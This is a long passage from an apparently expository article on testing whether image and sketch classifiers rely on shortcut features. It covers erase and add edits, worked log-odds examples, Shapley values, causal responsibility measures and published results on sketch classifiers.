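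Part of the explanation is that networks combine information from a wide area of the picture. In one test, a detector labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. When the researchers blanked out everything except the cat's pixels, the label became "cat". When they then put random noise outside the cat's box, it became "dog", although the cat had not changed. Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest other causes, including the sharp edges that pasting leaves and combinations of objects that rarely occur together in training photographs. But the detections still changed when they pasted copies of an object into the photograph it came from, so unusual combinations cannot fully explain the effect.

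Some of the possible causes apply only to detectors, such as the step that discards overlapping boxes. Sharp edges and mixed information can also affect an ordinary classifier, which has no separate boxes to show which object a score belongs to. This makes an add edit ambiguous. Suppose the raw scores are 1 for "sailboat" and 4 for "tent". If adding water raises "sailboat" to 3, the log-odds rise from −3 to −1. They rise by the same amount if the new lines instead make the canvas harder to recognize and lower "tent" to 2, although the water did nothing for "sailboat". The control object helps distinguish these cases, because a fence in the same place should make the canvas about as hard to recognize. Recording the raw score of a third label, such as "house", also helps by providing a reference point.

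If adding a feature doesn't change the prediction, the result is also ambiguous, because the classifier may not recognise a feature pasted in an unusual place, just as the detector did not always recognise the elephant. Before concluding that water doesn't influence whether the classifier predicts a tent, the tester should try adding water in the positions it occupies in real drawings.

### Inserting objects with image-editing models

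Researchers now often add features with generative models, which can blend an object into a photograph with matching light and no hard edge. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) applies such edits to pictures of faces, birds and plants, sometimes changing several attributes at once, and shows the classifier's score for each edited picture. Some edits make a bird look like a vermilion flycatcher. A higher score for that species would not indicate a shortcut, because the bird's appearance is part of what the label means.

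A generative model can also find a feature that nobody suspected. *DocVCE* (2025) describes a method that changes a scanned document as little as possible to make a classifier assign it to a different class. In some cases, inserting or deleting an identification number was enough. Such numbers are weak evidence of a document's type, so they are good candidates for a shortcut. But because the method searches for changes that work, its successes don't show how often adding a number to a random document would change the label.

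*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built around a language model. The program proposes features an image model may rely on, generates and edits pictures to test them, and reads the image model's scores. Once it has settled on a feature, it generates two new sets of pictures of the target object, one with the feature and one without. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, it starts another round, up to a maximum of 10. Most runs ended after 2 to 4 rounds.

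The program found that the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them. It also found that YOLOv8, a detector trained for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The final check compares groups of different pictures, so it is not strictly an add edit. Anything that tends to accompany a crosswalk in generated pictures, such as a wider road or better light, could contribute to the difference. Adding a crosswalk to one street scene holds more of the scene constant, but comparing groups covers many more scenes, so a careful tester would want both.

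*SpurLens* (2025) has a similar limitation because it compares existing photographs. It found that a bird feeder without a bird can lead LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to report a bird. One way to test this with an add edit is to ask LLaVA whether a garden photograph shows a bird, before and after inserting a feeder.

Image-editing models avoid the edge that pasting leaves, but they may change the picture elsewhere. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), the accuracy of leading detectors on partly regenerated photographs fell to about 55 percent after the researchers restored the fine pixel statistics of the background. The detectors had apparently relied on traces outside the region the editor was meant to change. A fair test therefore compares two pictures edited by the same program, one with the suspected feature added and the other with an unrelated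 object added. A tester can also repeat the edits with another program. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) erased objects to see how much they mattered to descriptions of a scene, and its main findings held when it repeated the edits with an editor of a very different design.

### When the missing feature is the evidence

A detector that relies on crosswalks is most dangerous when a pedestrian is on a street without one. As with Google PAIR's cats without a watermark, a photograph of that street contains nothing for a tester to erase. The Fisher vector classifier had the same weakness with boats, which it recognised mainly by the water at the bottom of the photograph. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, their heat map showed strong evidence against "boat", and the classifier output "aeroplane".

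In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a small CNN, to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep, but not in any test images. The model often labelled the test sheep as cows, presumably because every training image without a square had shown a cow.

Bacha and George applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to an output, to one of these misclassified sheep. It mostly highlighted the sheep. Someone who saw only this map might conclude that the model had based its output on the animal and confused two similar species. Adding a red square in the corner would test the real explanation directly. If the model relies on the square, the score for "sheep" should rise sharply even though the animal is unchanged.

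Choosing what to add is difficult because a program can erase every region of an image in turn, but it can't try adding everything the image lacks. Bacha and George used the training data to find the feature. They calculated which training images had most influenced the mistaken prediction, and these were images of sheep with the red square. They then calculated which pixels of those images mattered most, and the resulting map highlighted the square. Where the feature is less conspicuous, comparing the training images of the two classes by eye may suggest candidates.

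The host can also be an image of the correct class that lacks the feature, and in some cases it has to be. Li and colleagues tested their program on 130 models with planted shortcuts, each of which combines an ordinary object detector with a check for a second feature. These models give a low score when the object is absent, whether or not the feature is there, and lower their score when the object is present without the feature. For a vase model that depends on flowers, adding flowers to an empty vase would therefore raise the score, but adding them to a picture of a bicycle would not.

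In another experiment, Bacha and George compared the effects of a feature's presence and absence. They trained small CNNs on photographs of dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of dogs with a coloured square from 0 to 100 percent. They then measured accuracy on dogs without the square and on ships with the square added. As the share increased, the models soon began to label the ships with squares as dogs, but they still recognised most dogs without squares until nearly all the training dogs had one.

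A short calculation shows why the two tests should differ. Let *q* be the share of training dogs with a square. No training ship has one, so the evidence that a missing square provides about dog against ship, in log-odds, is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{no square}\mid\text{dog})}{P(\text{no square}\mid\text{ship})} = \ln(1-q)$$

A missing square has a value of −0.7 when half of the dogs have squares, −1.9 at 85 percent and −3.0 at 95 percent. The visible animal can easily outweigh the smaller values. A square that is present is conclusive in the training data even if only 5 percent of the dogs have one, because only dogs have them. A network may not weigh the evidence exactly like this, but the formula matches the pattern that Bacha and George found, and it also fits the horse photographs. Only a fifth of those had tags, so a missing tag has a value of about −0.2, and a test set full of untagged horses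 would hardly reveal the problem. Adding a tag to a picture of a single car did reveal it.

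## When erasing and adding disagree: redundant and interacting features

In the horse example, erasing the copyright tag and adding it both changed the label. Often only one of the two edits does, because they test different things.

Erasing tests whether a feature is necessary in an input, which means that the label changes when the feature is gone. Adding tests whether the feature is sufficient in a context, which means that inserting it there produces the label. Both terms apply to particular inputs. Water may be necessary in a sailboat drawing with a faint hull but not in one with a clear hull. The two tests have four possible pairs of results:

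| Does erasing change the label? | Does adding produce the label? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature decides the label in both inputs |
| No | Yes | The feature is redundant: it is enough, but so is something else in the original input |
| Yes | No | The feature works only together with something the host lacks |
| No | No | The model ignores the feature, or the feature's effect is too small or too dependent on others to show in these two inputs |

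The vase model that depends on flowers fits the third row if the drop in its score is large enough to change the label.

The last row is easy to misread, because a feature can matter even when neither erasing nor adding it changes the label. Suppose a classifier outputs "sailboat" whenever a drawing has at least two of three features: a hull, a mast and water. Erasing the water from a complete sailboat leaves two features, and adding water to a drawing of a tent gives it only one, so neither label changes. But water decides the label of every drawing that has either a hull or a mast but not both.

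Necessity and sufficiency also have statistical definitions. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes one in which the sufficiency of *x* for *y* is the probability of *y* given *x*, and its necessity is the probability of *x* given *y*. If someone calculated both from ordinary drawings and the labels a classifier gives them, water would score high on both even if the classifier used only the hull, because nearly all drawings with water are sailboats and nearly all sailboats have water. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) sets a similar standard. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one photograph "savannah", every photograph with a zebra should get that label. Testing water this way requires drawings of tents with water, which the training data hardly contain, so somebody has to draw them.

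### The sailboat calculation

Suppose that the log-odds of sailboat against tent, for drawings that all contain the same triangle, are

$$L(H,W) = -2 + 3H + 3W - 2HW$$

Here *H* is 1 if the drawing has a hull and 0 if it does not, and *W* is the same for water. This invented classifier has learned the shortcut, and gives these results:

| Drawing | Log-odds | Probability of sailboat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
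| Hull and water | 2 | 88% | Sailboat |
| Hull only | 1 | 73% | Sailboat |
| Water only | 1 | 73% | Sailboat |
| Neither | −2 | 12% | Tent |

Erasing the water from a complete sailboat lowers the log-odds from 2 to 1, so the label stays the same. Adding water to a tent raises them from −2 to 1, so the label becomes "sailboat". A tester who only erased water and checked only the label would conclude that the classifier ignores water, even though it mislabels every tent on a lake shore.

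The effect of water is 1 when the hull is present and 3 when it is absent. Features interact when the effect of one depends on another, and the difference between the two effects measures the interaction:

$$I = [L(1,1)-L(1,0)] - [L(0,1)-L(0,0)] = 1 - 3 = -2$$

The first bracket is the effect of water in the erase edit, and the second is its effect in the add edit. In real drawings, the sailboat and the tent also differ in other ways, and those differences may cause some of the gap between the two effects.

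A second classifier uses only the hull, with log-odds of −2 + 4*H*. It gives the same scores as the first for a sailboat with water (2) and a tent without it (−2), and erasing the water doesn't change either classifier's label for the sailboat. The scores do distinguish the two, because erasing the water lowers the log-odds by 1 in the first classifier and by 0 in the second. With a real model, a drop of 1 might come from the edit itself, so the tester should compare it with the drop from erasing an unrelated stroke.

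Erasing the hull and leaving the water separates the classifiers more clearly. The first still outputs "sailboat", at 73 percent, while the second outputs "tent", at 88 percent. A triangle above a line of water doesn't need an obvious correct label, because the test is only of what the classifier responds to. Erasing both features lowers the log-odds of "sailboat" by 4 in both classifiers. In the first, this is twice the sum of their separate effects, which shows that when only one feature was erased, the other compensated for it. In the second, erasing the hull alone lowers the log-odds by the same 4.

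Features can be redundant without interacting. With log-odds of −2 + 3*H* + 3*W*, erasing the water from a complete sailboat lowers the log-odds from 4 to 1, and adding it to a tent raises them from −2 to 1. Both edits change the log-odds by 3, but only adding the water changes the label. The probabilities change by 25 and 61 percentage points, so someone who compared them would see an interaction that isn't there in the log-odds.

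An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature. The tester should also read the scores and erase features in pairs. A drawing of seven strokes has 21 pairs and 128 possible subsets, so a program can try them all. A photograph divided into 196 tiles has 19,110 pairs and far too many subsets to test. Even erasing a pair may not change the label. If a hull, a mast and water are each enough for the label, erasing any two leaves the third. Similarly, a fragment of the watermark was enough when Google PAIR used a finer grid.

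### The same average from opposite classifiers

Many explanation tools reduce such results to one number per feature. The most common is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time to an input that has none of them. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

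In the first sailboat classifier, water adds 3 if it arrives before the hull and 1 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_W = \frac{3 + 1}{2} = 2$$

The hull's value is also 2, so the two values add up to the difference of 4 between a complete sailboat and a bare triangle. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of a feature's effects in the add edit and the erase edit. The shortcut can be seen from these values, because the classifier that uses only the hull gives 4 for the hull and 0 for water.

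But the average doesn't show how the features work together. A third classifier has log-odds of −2 + *H* + *W* + 2*HW*. It also gives 2 for both features and −2 for neither, but it gives −1 for either one alone. Adding water raises the log-odds by 1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is again 2. Unlike the first classifier, this one correctly labels a tent on a lake shore but mistakes a sailboat on a trailer for a tent. A developer who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which mistake to expect.

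*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common explanation methods failed to reliably identify necessary or sufficient features. It also reports that looking for only one kind could miss important features that looking for the other would reveal.

### Causes that are each enough

Philosophers have long discussed overdetermined events, which have several causes that would each have been enough. They usually start with the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the event would not have happened without it. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match will burn it down. Neither match passes the test, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. Checking whether erasing a feature changes the label is also a but-for test, so it misses both of two features when either alone is enough to produce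 the label.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, treat a classifier as a causal model with pixels as inputs and the label as output. Under the definition they use, a set of feature values is a cause of the label if it meets three conditions: (1) the input actually has those values and that label; (2) changing the values changes the label, if necessary while keeping some other features fixed; and (3) no smaller part of the set meets condition 2.

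In the first sailboat classifier, the hull and the water together are a cause of the label "sailboat", and neither is a cause alone. In the classifier that uses only the hull, erasing both features also changes the label, but erasing the hull is enough. The pair therefore fails the third condition, and water is not part of any cause. The definition separates a redundant feature from an unused one, even though erasing either alone leaves the label unchanged.

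Chockler and Halpern then define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that produces the label in every context under consideration. The set must also contain part of a cause of the label in every context where those values and that label occur together. For the first classifier, water alone and the hull alone are each an explanation of "sailboat".

Chockler and Halpern developed this account in response to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). In that paper, Mothilal and colleagues measured necessity by changing one feature alone, and sufficiency by fixing that feature while varying the others. Chockler and Halpern say the paper's definition requires some part of the explanation to be a complete cause by itself in each context. Their counterexample is an election in which three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to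 win. Intuitively, one person's vote explains the victory. Under the stricter definition, only all three votes together explain it, because when all three people vote for the candidate, no smaller group of votes is a cause.

The same happens with a photograph of a cat when any one of three pairs of features is enough for the label: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. The stricter definition accepts only all three pairs together. Chockler and Halpern's version is better for finding shortcuts here, since "hull and water" would hide that water alone is enough.

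The result of erasing a feature also depends on which inputs are tested. Chockler and Halpern describe a collection in which every photograph shows a whole cat. Changing the pixels of a small head might never change the label, because the body is always visible. The head becomes necessary only in photographs where something hides the rest of the cat. The equivalent test for the sailboat classifier uses drawings with an incomplete hull, and a game that ends as soon as the network recognises the drawing may supply some.

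This account assumes that changing one pixel does not change any other. Chockler and Halpern say this is generally untrue, because a cat's ear in one place makes an eye below it likely. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, defend the assumption for images because covering part of a picture leaves the other pixels unchanged. The second view suits erase and add edits better, because the tester edits the image file, and deleting the water around a boat leaves the boat's pixels as they were. The correlation between ears and eyes still matters for judging whether the edited picture looks natural.

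### How much responsibility the water has

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2018 version), Chockler and Halpern extended the definition of a cause with a degree of responsibility. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make a feature critical, so that removing it changes the label, its responsibility is

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

A feature that is not part of any cause has responsibility 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates degrees of responsibility with elections. In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is already critical and has responsibility 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) adds that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

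When a drawing has both a hull and water, the water becomes critical to the first sailboat classifier once the hull is removed. That is one other change, so the water's responsibility is 1/2, and so is the hull's. The third classifier needs both features, so each has responsibility 1. Responsibility therefore distinguishes two classifiers that have the same Shapley values. The two responsibilities add up to 2 in the third classifier, so responsibility isn't a share of a total. It also doesn't depend on how far the score moves, as long as the label changes.

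Chockler and Kelly's paper uses a variant called sufficient responsibility. It starts from a fully masked image and looks for minimal sets of pixels that restore the label. A pixel's value is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it. Applied to whole features, with the triangle always visible, the measures for water are:

| Classifier | Shapley value | Responsibility | Sufficient responsibility |
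|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both features are needed | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only the hull counts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Responsibility also depends on which changes the tester allows. In another election in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and all 11 go to the winner. If the first voter can split the 8 votes evenly, that single change makes the second voter critical, with a responsibility of 1/2. If the first voter cannot split them, the 3 votes never decide the result. Similarly, water beside a large hull may make no difference while the hull is complete or absent but decide the label when the tester erases half of the hull.

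*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) points out that a tester can calculate responsibility without access to the classifier's internals, but that the result explains only a single output, not the classifier's general behaviour.

### A starfish with four explanations

Exact calculation is possible only for very small images, so Chockler and colleagues wrote a program, ReX, that approximates it. ReX divides a photograph at random into four rectangles, tries every combination of masked and visible rectangles, and subdivides those that keep the label. It repeats this with 20 starting divisions, ranks the pixels, and adds them to a masked image in that order until the original label returns.

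On average, the pixels each classifier needed covered about 3 to 4 percent of the picture for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, two CNNs, and 14 to 22 percent for a vision transformer. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, ReX found that the area around the rear tyre was enough for "bus". It also found a separate set of pixels around the front tyre, which was enough only with a small part of the rear tyre included. A photograph of a starfish contained four separate sets, each enough for "starfish".

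The starfish photograph also shows how a common test of explanations can mislead. The test deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance and grades an explanation higher if the classifier's score falls quickly. The starfish's score fell slowly because the other sets of pixels still supported the label after the program had deleted the first. The score fell much faster for a bison photograph that had only one important area. Chockler and colleagues therefore argue that a slow drop may reflect redundancy in the photograph rather than a poor explanation.

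A set of pixels that is enough to produce a label on one masked background may not be enough on another. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labelled "ladybug". When they uncovered a few more pixels of the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20), ResNet50 changed the label to "eft", a young newt. It labelled the complete photograph "ladybug" again. So whether a set is sufficient depends on which other pixels are visible, even when they all come from the original photograph.

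Sufficient pixels can also restore the label with very little confidence. In a photograph of a washbasin, they gave the right label a probability of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. A larger set of pixels that was both sufficient and necessary gave it about 0.76. The pixels outside this larger set lowered the probability, even though ResNet50 labelled some of them "washbasin" when given them alone.

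### Fifty pixels out of a thousand

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) used a much higher threshold. They looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for a CNN to reach 99 percent confidence on CIFAR-10. Starting with the whole picture, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the confidence least, replacing it with the average value over all images. On average, fewer than 5 percent of the pixels were enough, or about 50 of the 1,024 in each picture.

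The researchers then kept exactly 5 percent of every image and measured the accuracy of ResNet18. They tested networks that had learned from full images and others that had learned only from 5 percent subsets:

| Pixels in the test images | Network trained on full images | Network trained on the same kind of subset |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | – |
| 5%, chosen by the procedure | 94.8% | 95.0% |
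| 5%, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

With ten classes, guessing is right 10 percent of the time. Four people who labeled 100 of the images after seeing only the chosen 5 percent of each were right 19.2 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for people who see the full images.

The 94.8 percent is not very surprising, because the procedure keeps the pixels that best preserve the network's own answer. It is more surprising that so few pixels are enough, and that people can make so little sense of them. Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them could label the subsets of unseen images. This conclusion may be too strong, since the first network's answer determined which pixels remained, and their arrangement may have passed that answer on to the new networks. The researchers selected pixels for the predicted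 label instead of the true one, but the two matched about 95 percent of the time.

Training rewards a network for correct labels, and many different patterns of pixels can lead to them, so a sufficient subset need not make sense to a person. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's subsets to another that differed only in its random starting weights, accuracy fell from 94.8 to 25.8 percent. Almost empty pictures are also unlike the full images a network is trained on, and that training doesn't teach it to be uncertain about them. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for a classifier finding strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to people.

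Some subsets from ImageNet were easier to interpret. Inception-v3 reached 90 percent confidence from an average of 9 percent of the picture, and the pixels often lay near the borders, away from the object. For a giant panda, they included bamboo. For a pizza, they were mostly the outline of the plate and the table behind it. Carter and colleagues think this suggests that the network might mislabel other round objects on tables. These pixels are good candidates for a shortcut, but the pizza alone may also have been enough for the label, just as the hull is enough in the sailboat drawing. To test whether the network needed the plate and table, someone would have to mask them and leave the pizza visible.

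## Erasing, moving and adding strokes in sketch classifiers

To erase the masts in the photograph of a dock, a user had to paint over them and an inpainting program had to generate the sky behind them. In a drawing stored as a list of strokes, a mast is one item, and deleting it restores the blank paper underneath, so the tester doesn't have to choose a fill. Strokes are also easy to move. Qu and colleagues, who built the SketchXAI network, point out that shifting strokes slightly may leave a sketch looking the same, while shifting pixels makes a photograph look peculiar.

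### When strokes and parts do not match

A stroke often corresponds to one part of the object, such as a mast or a ray of the sun. But a player can also draw two parts in one stroke, for example by continuing from a ship's hull into the waves without lifting the pen. Deleting that stroke erases both the hull, a core feature, and the waves, an incidental one. Because the file stores the stroke as a sequence of points, the tester can delete only the points that come after the hull.

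One part can also consist of several strokes. If the waves are five short curves, the tester has to delete all five. Erasing the water is harder when the same line also forms the bottom edge of the hull, because deleting it leaves the hull open. The tester can then close the hull with a new line or choose a different drawing.

Sketches have few enough strokes that a person can sort them into parts by hand. According to Qu and colleagues, more than 90 percent of Quick, Draw! sketches have at most 10 strokes.

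### Shape, location and order

The SketchXAI network receives the location, shape and order of each stroke. The location is the position of the stroke's first point on the canvas, the shape is the sequence of points measured from that first point, and the order is the stroke's place in the drawing sequence. A recurrent network, which reads the points one after another in both directions, converts the shape into a list of numbers. Simpler components do the same for location and order. SketchXAI adds the three lists, and a transformer then relates all the strokes to each other and produces the scores.

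This format is convenient for editing. To move a stroke, the tester changes two numbers. Erasing one leaves the others where they are, which isn't true of Ha and Eck's format. But if the water is the third of six strokes, deleting it moves the last three up one place in the order, so the network receives four changes instead of one. The tester can avoid this by keeping the old order numbers, if the program allows it.

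Qu and colleagues left out one kind of information at a time, and accuracy fell most, from 86 to 31 percent, when they left out shape. An accuracy of 31 percent is still about a hundred times better than guessing among 345 categories, so the starting points and order of the strokes reveal a good deal about what a drawing shows.

Such comparisons are ablations, which remove a component of the model, whereas an erase edit leaves the model unchanged. Researchers usually train each ablated version separately, and a network trained without location can learn to extract more from shape and order. The drop of 4.7 percentage points without location therefore measures how much location adds when the network could compensate during training. The complete network may rely on location much more heavily. For example, a sailboat classifier might give the water a large weight only when it is at the bottom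 of the page, while a version trained without location would have learned to recognise the hull. Moving the water in one drawing and running the complete network tests this directly.

### Moving strokes to raise the score

Qu and colleagues automated such movements in a method called stroke location inversion. It solves

$$\min_{l_1,\dots,l_N}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(l_1,\dots,l_N),\,y\big)$$

Here *l* with a subscript is the location of one of the *N* strokes, *f* is the trained network applied to the drawing with its strokes at those locations, *y* is the label the experimenter has chosen, and the outer function is the cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the weights to fit the drawings, whereas inversion keeps the weights and stroke shapes fixed and adjusts the locations step by step to raise the network's confidence in *y*. The researchers ran 100 steps per drawing, which took a few seconds.

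The method has two uses, recovery and transfer. In recovery, a program scatters the strokes at random, and the optimisation is meant to restore the classifier's confidence in the original label. In transfer, the drawing starts intact, and the optimisation moves its strokes to raise the classifier's confidence in a different label.

When the researchers scattered the strokes of a sun, the optimisation moved them back around the circle. This suggests that the network has learned where the rays belong, because if it only counted short lines, their positions would not have affected its output. In one drawing of a tree, moving mostly one stroke turned what looked like a flower's stem into a trunk, which shows that this stroke's position matters a great deal.

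In another result for a tree, the classifier's confidence rose from 32.81 to 95.45 percent after one step, although the picture showed no convincing change. The log-odds of "tree" against all other labels rose by about 3.8. A tester who moved a line of water and saw a similar change might conclude that the classifier depends on where the water is, when moving some other stroke slightly would have had the same effect. The strokes of a cell phone did not end up in a sensible arrangement, which Qu and colleagues take as a sign that the network has not properly learned how the parts fit together.

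In the transfer task, the optimisation turned a sun into something the network confidently labelled "apple". Qu and colleagues describe this as a weakness to a "pineapple attack", since the result resembles a pineapple. This is a good lead, because a classifier that labels a pineapple "apple" may be relying on little more than a round outline. Another possible explanation is that the network had no pineapple label. The 30 categories they selected for these experiments include apple but not pineapple, so if the network in this example was trained only on those, "apple" may have been the closest label available.

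The optimisation can also push a stroke off the canvas, which in effect erases it. Qu and colleagues gave it three circles and the label "sun", expecting it to remove two. It removed one, and the other two got stuck pulling against each other. So when the optimisation fails to reach a label, some arrangement of the strokes might still produce it.

The researchers then took 1,000 drawings from each of the 30 categories and moved them towards every other category. Drawings of almost everything could become "bread" with high confidence. When the researchers replaced the bread category with bus, the same was true of "baseball bat", while "eye" was the hardest label to reach. Many of the bread drawings look like other things, such as a shirt, and some baseball bats look like knives. Drawings with many strokes were also easier to transform, presumably because the optimisation had more strokes to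 change. If adding a stroke changes a drawing's label to "bread", that is therefore weak evidence that the stroke has any special connection with bread.

Inversion searches for arrangements that raise the score, so its successes show what is sufficient for a label, not how much the network relies on a stroke in its usual place. But if the water ended up at the bottom of the page from many random starting positions, a tester would have a reason to move it away in real drawings and measure the effect.

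### Finding a stroke to erase

A tester who doesn't already suspect particular strokes needs some way to rank them. Heat maps designed for photographs help little. When Qu and colleagues applied several kinds to sketches, the maps tended to highlight most of the drawing, since nearly all the ink helps to identify the object. Maps of a network's attention to single points were noisy and differed between the left and right sides of a symmetrical castle.

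Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks*, instead calculated a value for each stroke, using gradients. Most sketch classifiers receive pixels, and the usual program for converting strokes into pixels either colours a pixel or leaves it blank. This abrupt step prevents the calculation from continuing back from the pixels to the strokes. The researchers' coarse method draws every stroke as a separate image and adds the images together. The value for stroke *i* is then

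$$A_i = \frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial X}\,\omega_i$$

where *F* is the network's output, *X* is the complete picture, and *ω* is 1 on the pixels of stroke *i* and 0 elsewhere. In other words, the method keeps the gradients that lie on the stroke. A long stroke covers more pixels than a short one, so its total can be larger for that reason alone.

Their fine method makes the darkness of each pixel depend smoothly on its distance from the nearest line, so the calculation can continue to a stroke's individual points. If one stroke draws both the hull and the water, this method gives separate values for the points in each half.

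To test what erasing does, the researchers looked for the short stroke whose removal raised the classifier's loss most. They also tried removing the 5 or 15 most damaging points. The classifier was a ResNet-18, and the drawings came from Quick, Draw! and TU-Berlin, an older collection with 250 categories of 80 sketches each. Accuracy changed as follows:

| What they removed | Quick, Draw! | TU-Berlin |
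|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| One stroke, length up to 5 | 65.7% | 71.5% |
| One stroke, length up to 15 | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| 5 points | 65.1% | 70.2% |
| 15 points | 63.7% | 68.1% |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues present this as an attack that exposes how vulnerable sketch classifiers are. The drops in accuracy are quite small for an attack that always picks the most damaging candidate. Some drawings may have had no stroke short enough to remove, and accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. The results also include no comparison with removing short strokes at random, so it is unclear how much choosing the most damaging stroke contributed. The limit on stroke length also rules out many features of interest. The researchers kept it low because removals of 20 or more became visible, and a line of water across the page would usually be longer than that.

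Some strokes lower the score for the correct answer. In a separate task, a network matched drawings of shoes to photographs of the same shoes. When the researchers removed strokes with low values under the coarse method, the share of drawings matched correctly at the first attempt rose from 33.4 to 36.1 percent. A tester who ranks strokes should therefore also look for those whose removal raises the score.

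Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked seven people with a background in AI research to interpret the maps. Participants saw four drawings with their maps and had to pick the only drawing the classifier had labelled correctly. They picked the right one about 76 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The drawings themselves may explain part of this success, because participants could guess that the classifier would mislabel a badly drawn cat.

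*Prediction With Visual Evidence* (2023) describes a method that explains why a classifier chose a label by sorting the sketch's strokes into evidence for and against that label. One component divides the sketch into strokes while preserving their geometry. Another, the counterfactual map generator, finds the strokes that matter most for a given category. Showing both kinds of evidence is useful for choosing between two labels, such as sailboat and tent. The researchers tested the method on TU-Berlin and Sketchy-COCO, and report that its explanations were more discriminative and easier for people to understand than those of existing methods.

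An explanation can be easy to understand and still be inaccurate. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues note that explanations that follow a model's computation more closely are usually harder for people to interpret. If a map marks the water as strong evidence for "sailboat", the tester still has to delete the water and run the classifier to check this.

Some recognisers work from a table of measurements instead of the strokes themselves. In *Towards an Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Sketched Diagram Recognition*, Singh, Imtiaz and Blagojevic (2023) studied a program that classifies each stroke in a diagram as text or part of a shape. It uses 114 measurements per stroke, including curvature, size and timing, and they used SHAP to estimate how much each one contributed to the result. The program misclassified one text stroke as a shape. The density of the strokes around it had counted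 towards "shape", while the length of the next stroke had counted towards "text". Both measurements depend on neighbouring strokes, so deleting one stroke changes the measurements of several others and can have effects that no single SHAP value predicts.

### Labels for the elements of a drawing

To count how often water accompanies sailboats, somebody has to record which drawings have water. In *SEA*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of annotation for CommonSketch, a collection of 23,100 drawings in 300 classes. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, proposed elements that people typically draw for each class, such as wings for a bird or a handle for a mug. Human annotators removed unsuitable suggestions and marked each remaining element as present or absent in each drawing. Typical elements are not necessarily core features, so a tester would still have to judge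 which ones belong to the meaning of the label.

A tester can use the labels to check for a correlation before editing anything. But the labels don't show where the element is, and the drawings are stored as pictures without a list of strokes, so to erase it the tester has to find its pixels, as with a photograph.

Park and colleagues used the labels to develop a score for how economical a drawing is. The score is high when a classifier recognises the object although the drawing contains few of the possible elements. For one drawing of a hat, which contained 25 percent of the elements, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.994. For another hat, which contained 37.5 percent, the probability was only 0.137. These are different drawings, so the extra element may be unrelated to the drop. Erasing it from the second hat would test that.

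A shortcut could also raise the score. If a classifier recognised a sailboat with no hull because of the water under it, the drawing would appear very economical. But the high probability would come from the classifier's reliance on the water, and a person might not recognise the boat at all.

The classifier in this work is also of a newer kind than the SketchXAI network, which had the best reported accuracy when it appeared in 2023. It is a zero-shot classifier, which compares a picture with the names of the classes without first learning from labelled examples of them. A tester therefore has no training set in which to count how many sailboat sketches include water, and has to depend more on edits. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, use sketches for a different purpose, generating them to explain what classifiers have found in photographs of faces and skin.

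### Drawings that another network cut short

A sketch may lack a stroke because the player never intended to draw it, or because the game stopped first. Writing for Google in *Introducing the Kaggle “Quick, Draw!” Doodle Recognition Challenge*, Deselaers and Walker (2018) explain that the computer recognised some drawings before the player had finished. These unfinished drawings range from nearly complete to only a fraction of the object, and are "probably fairly common" among the recognised drawings. This implies that recognition ended the round, but neither they nor Google's page for the game says so explicitly. The Daily Dot, a news site, reports that the player moves on when the network guesses correctly or time runs out.

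Drawing times fit this account. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion drawings from the game and found a median of 9.6 seconds, less than half of the 20 seconds allowed.

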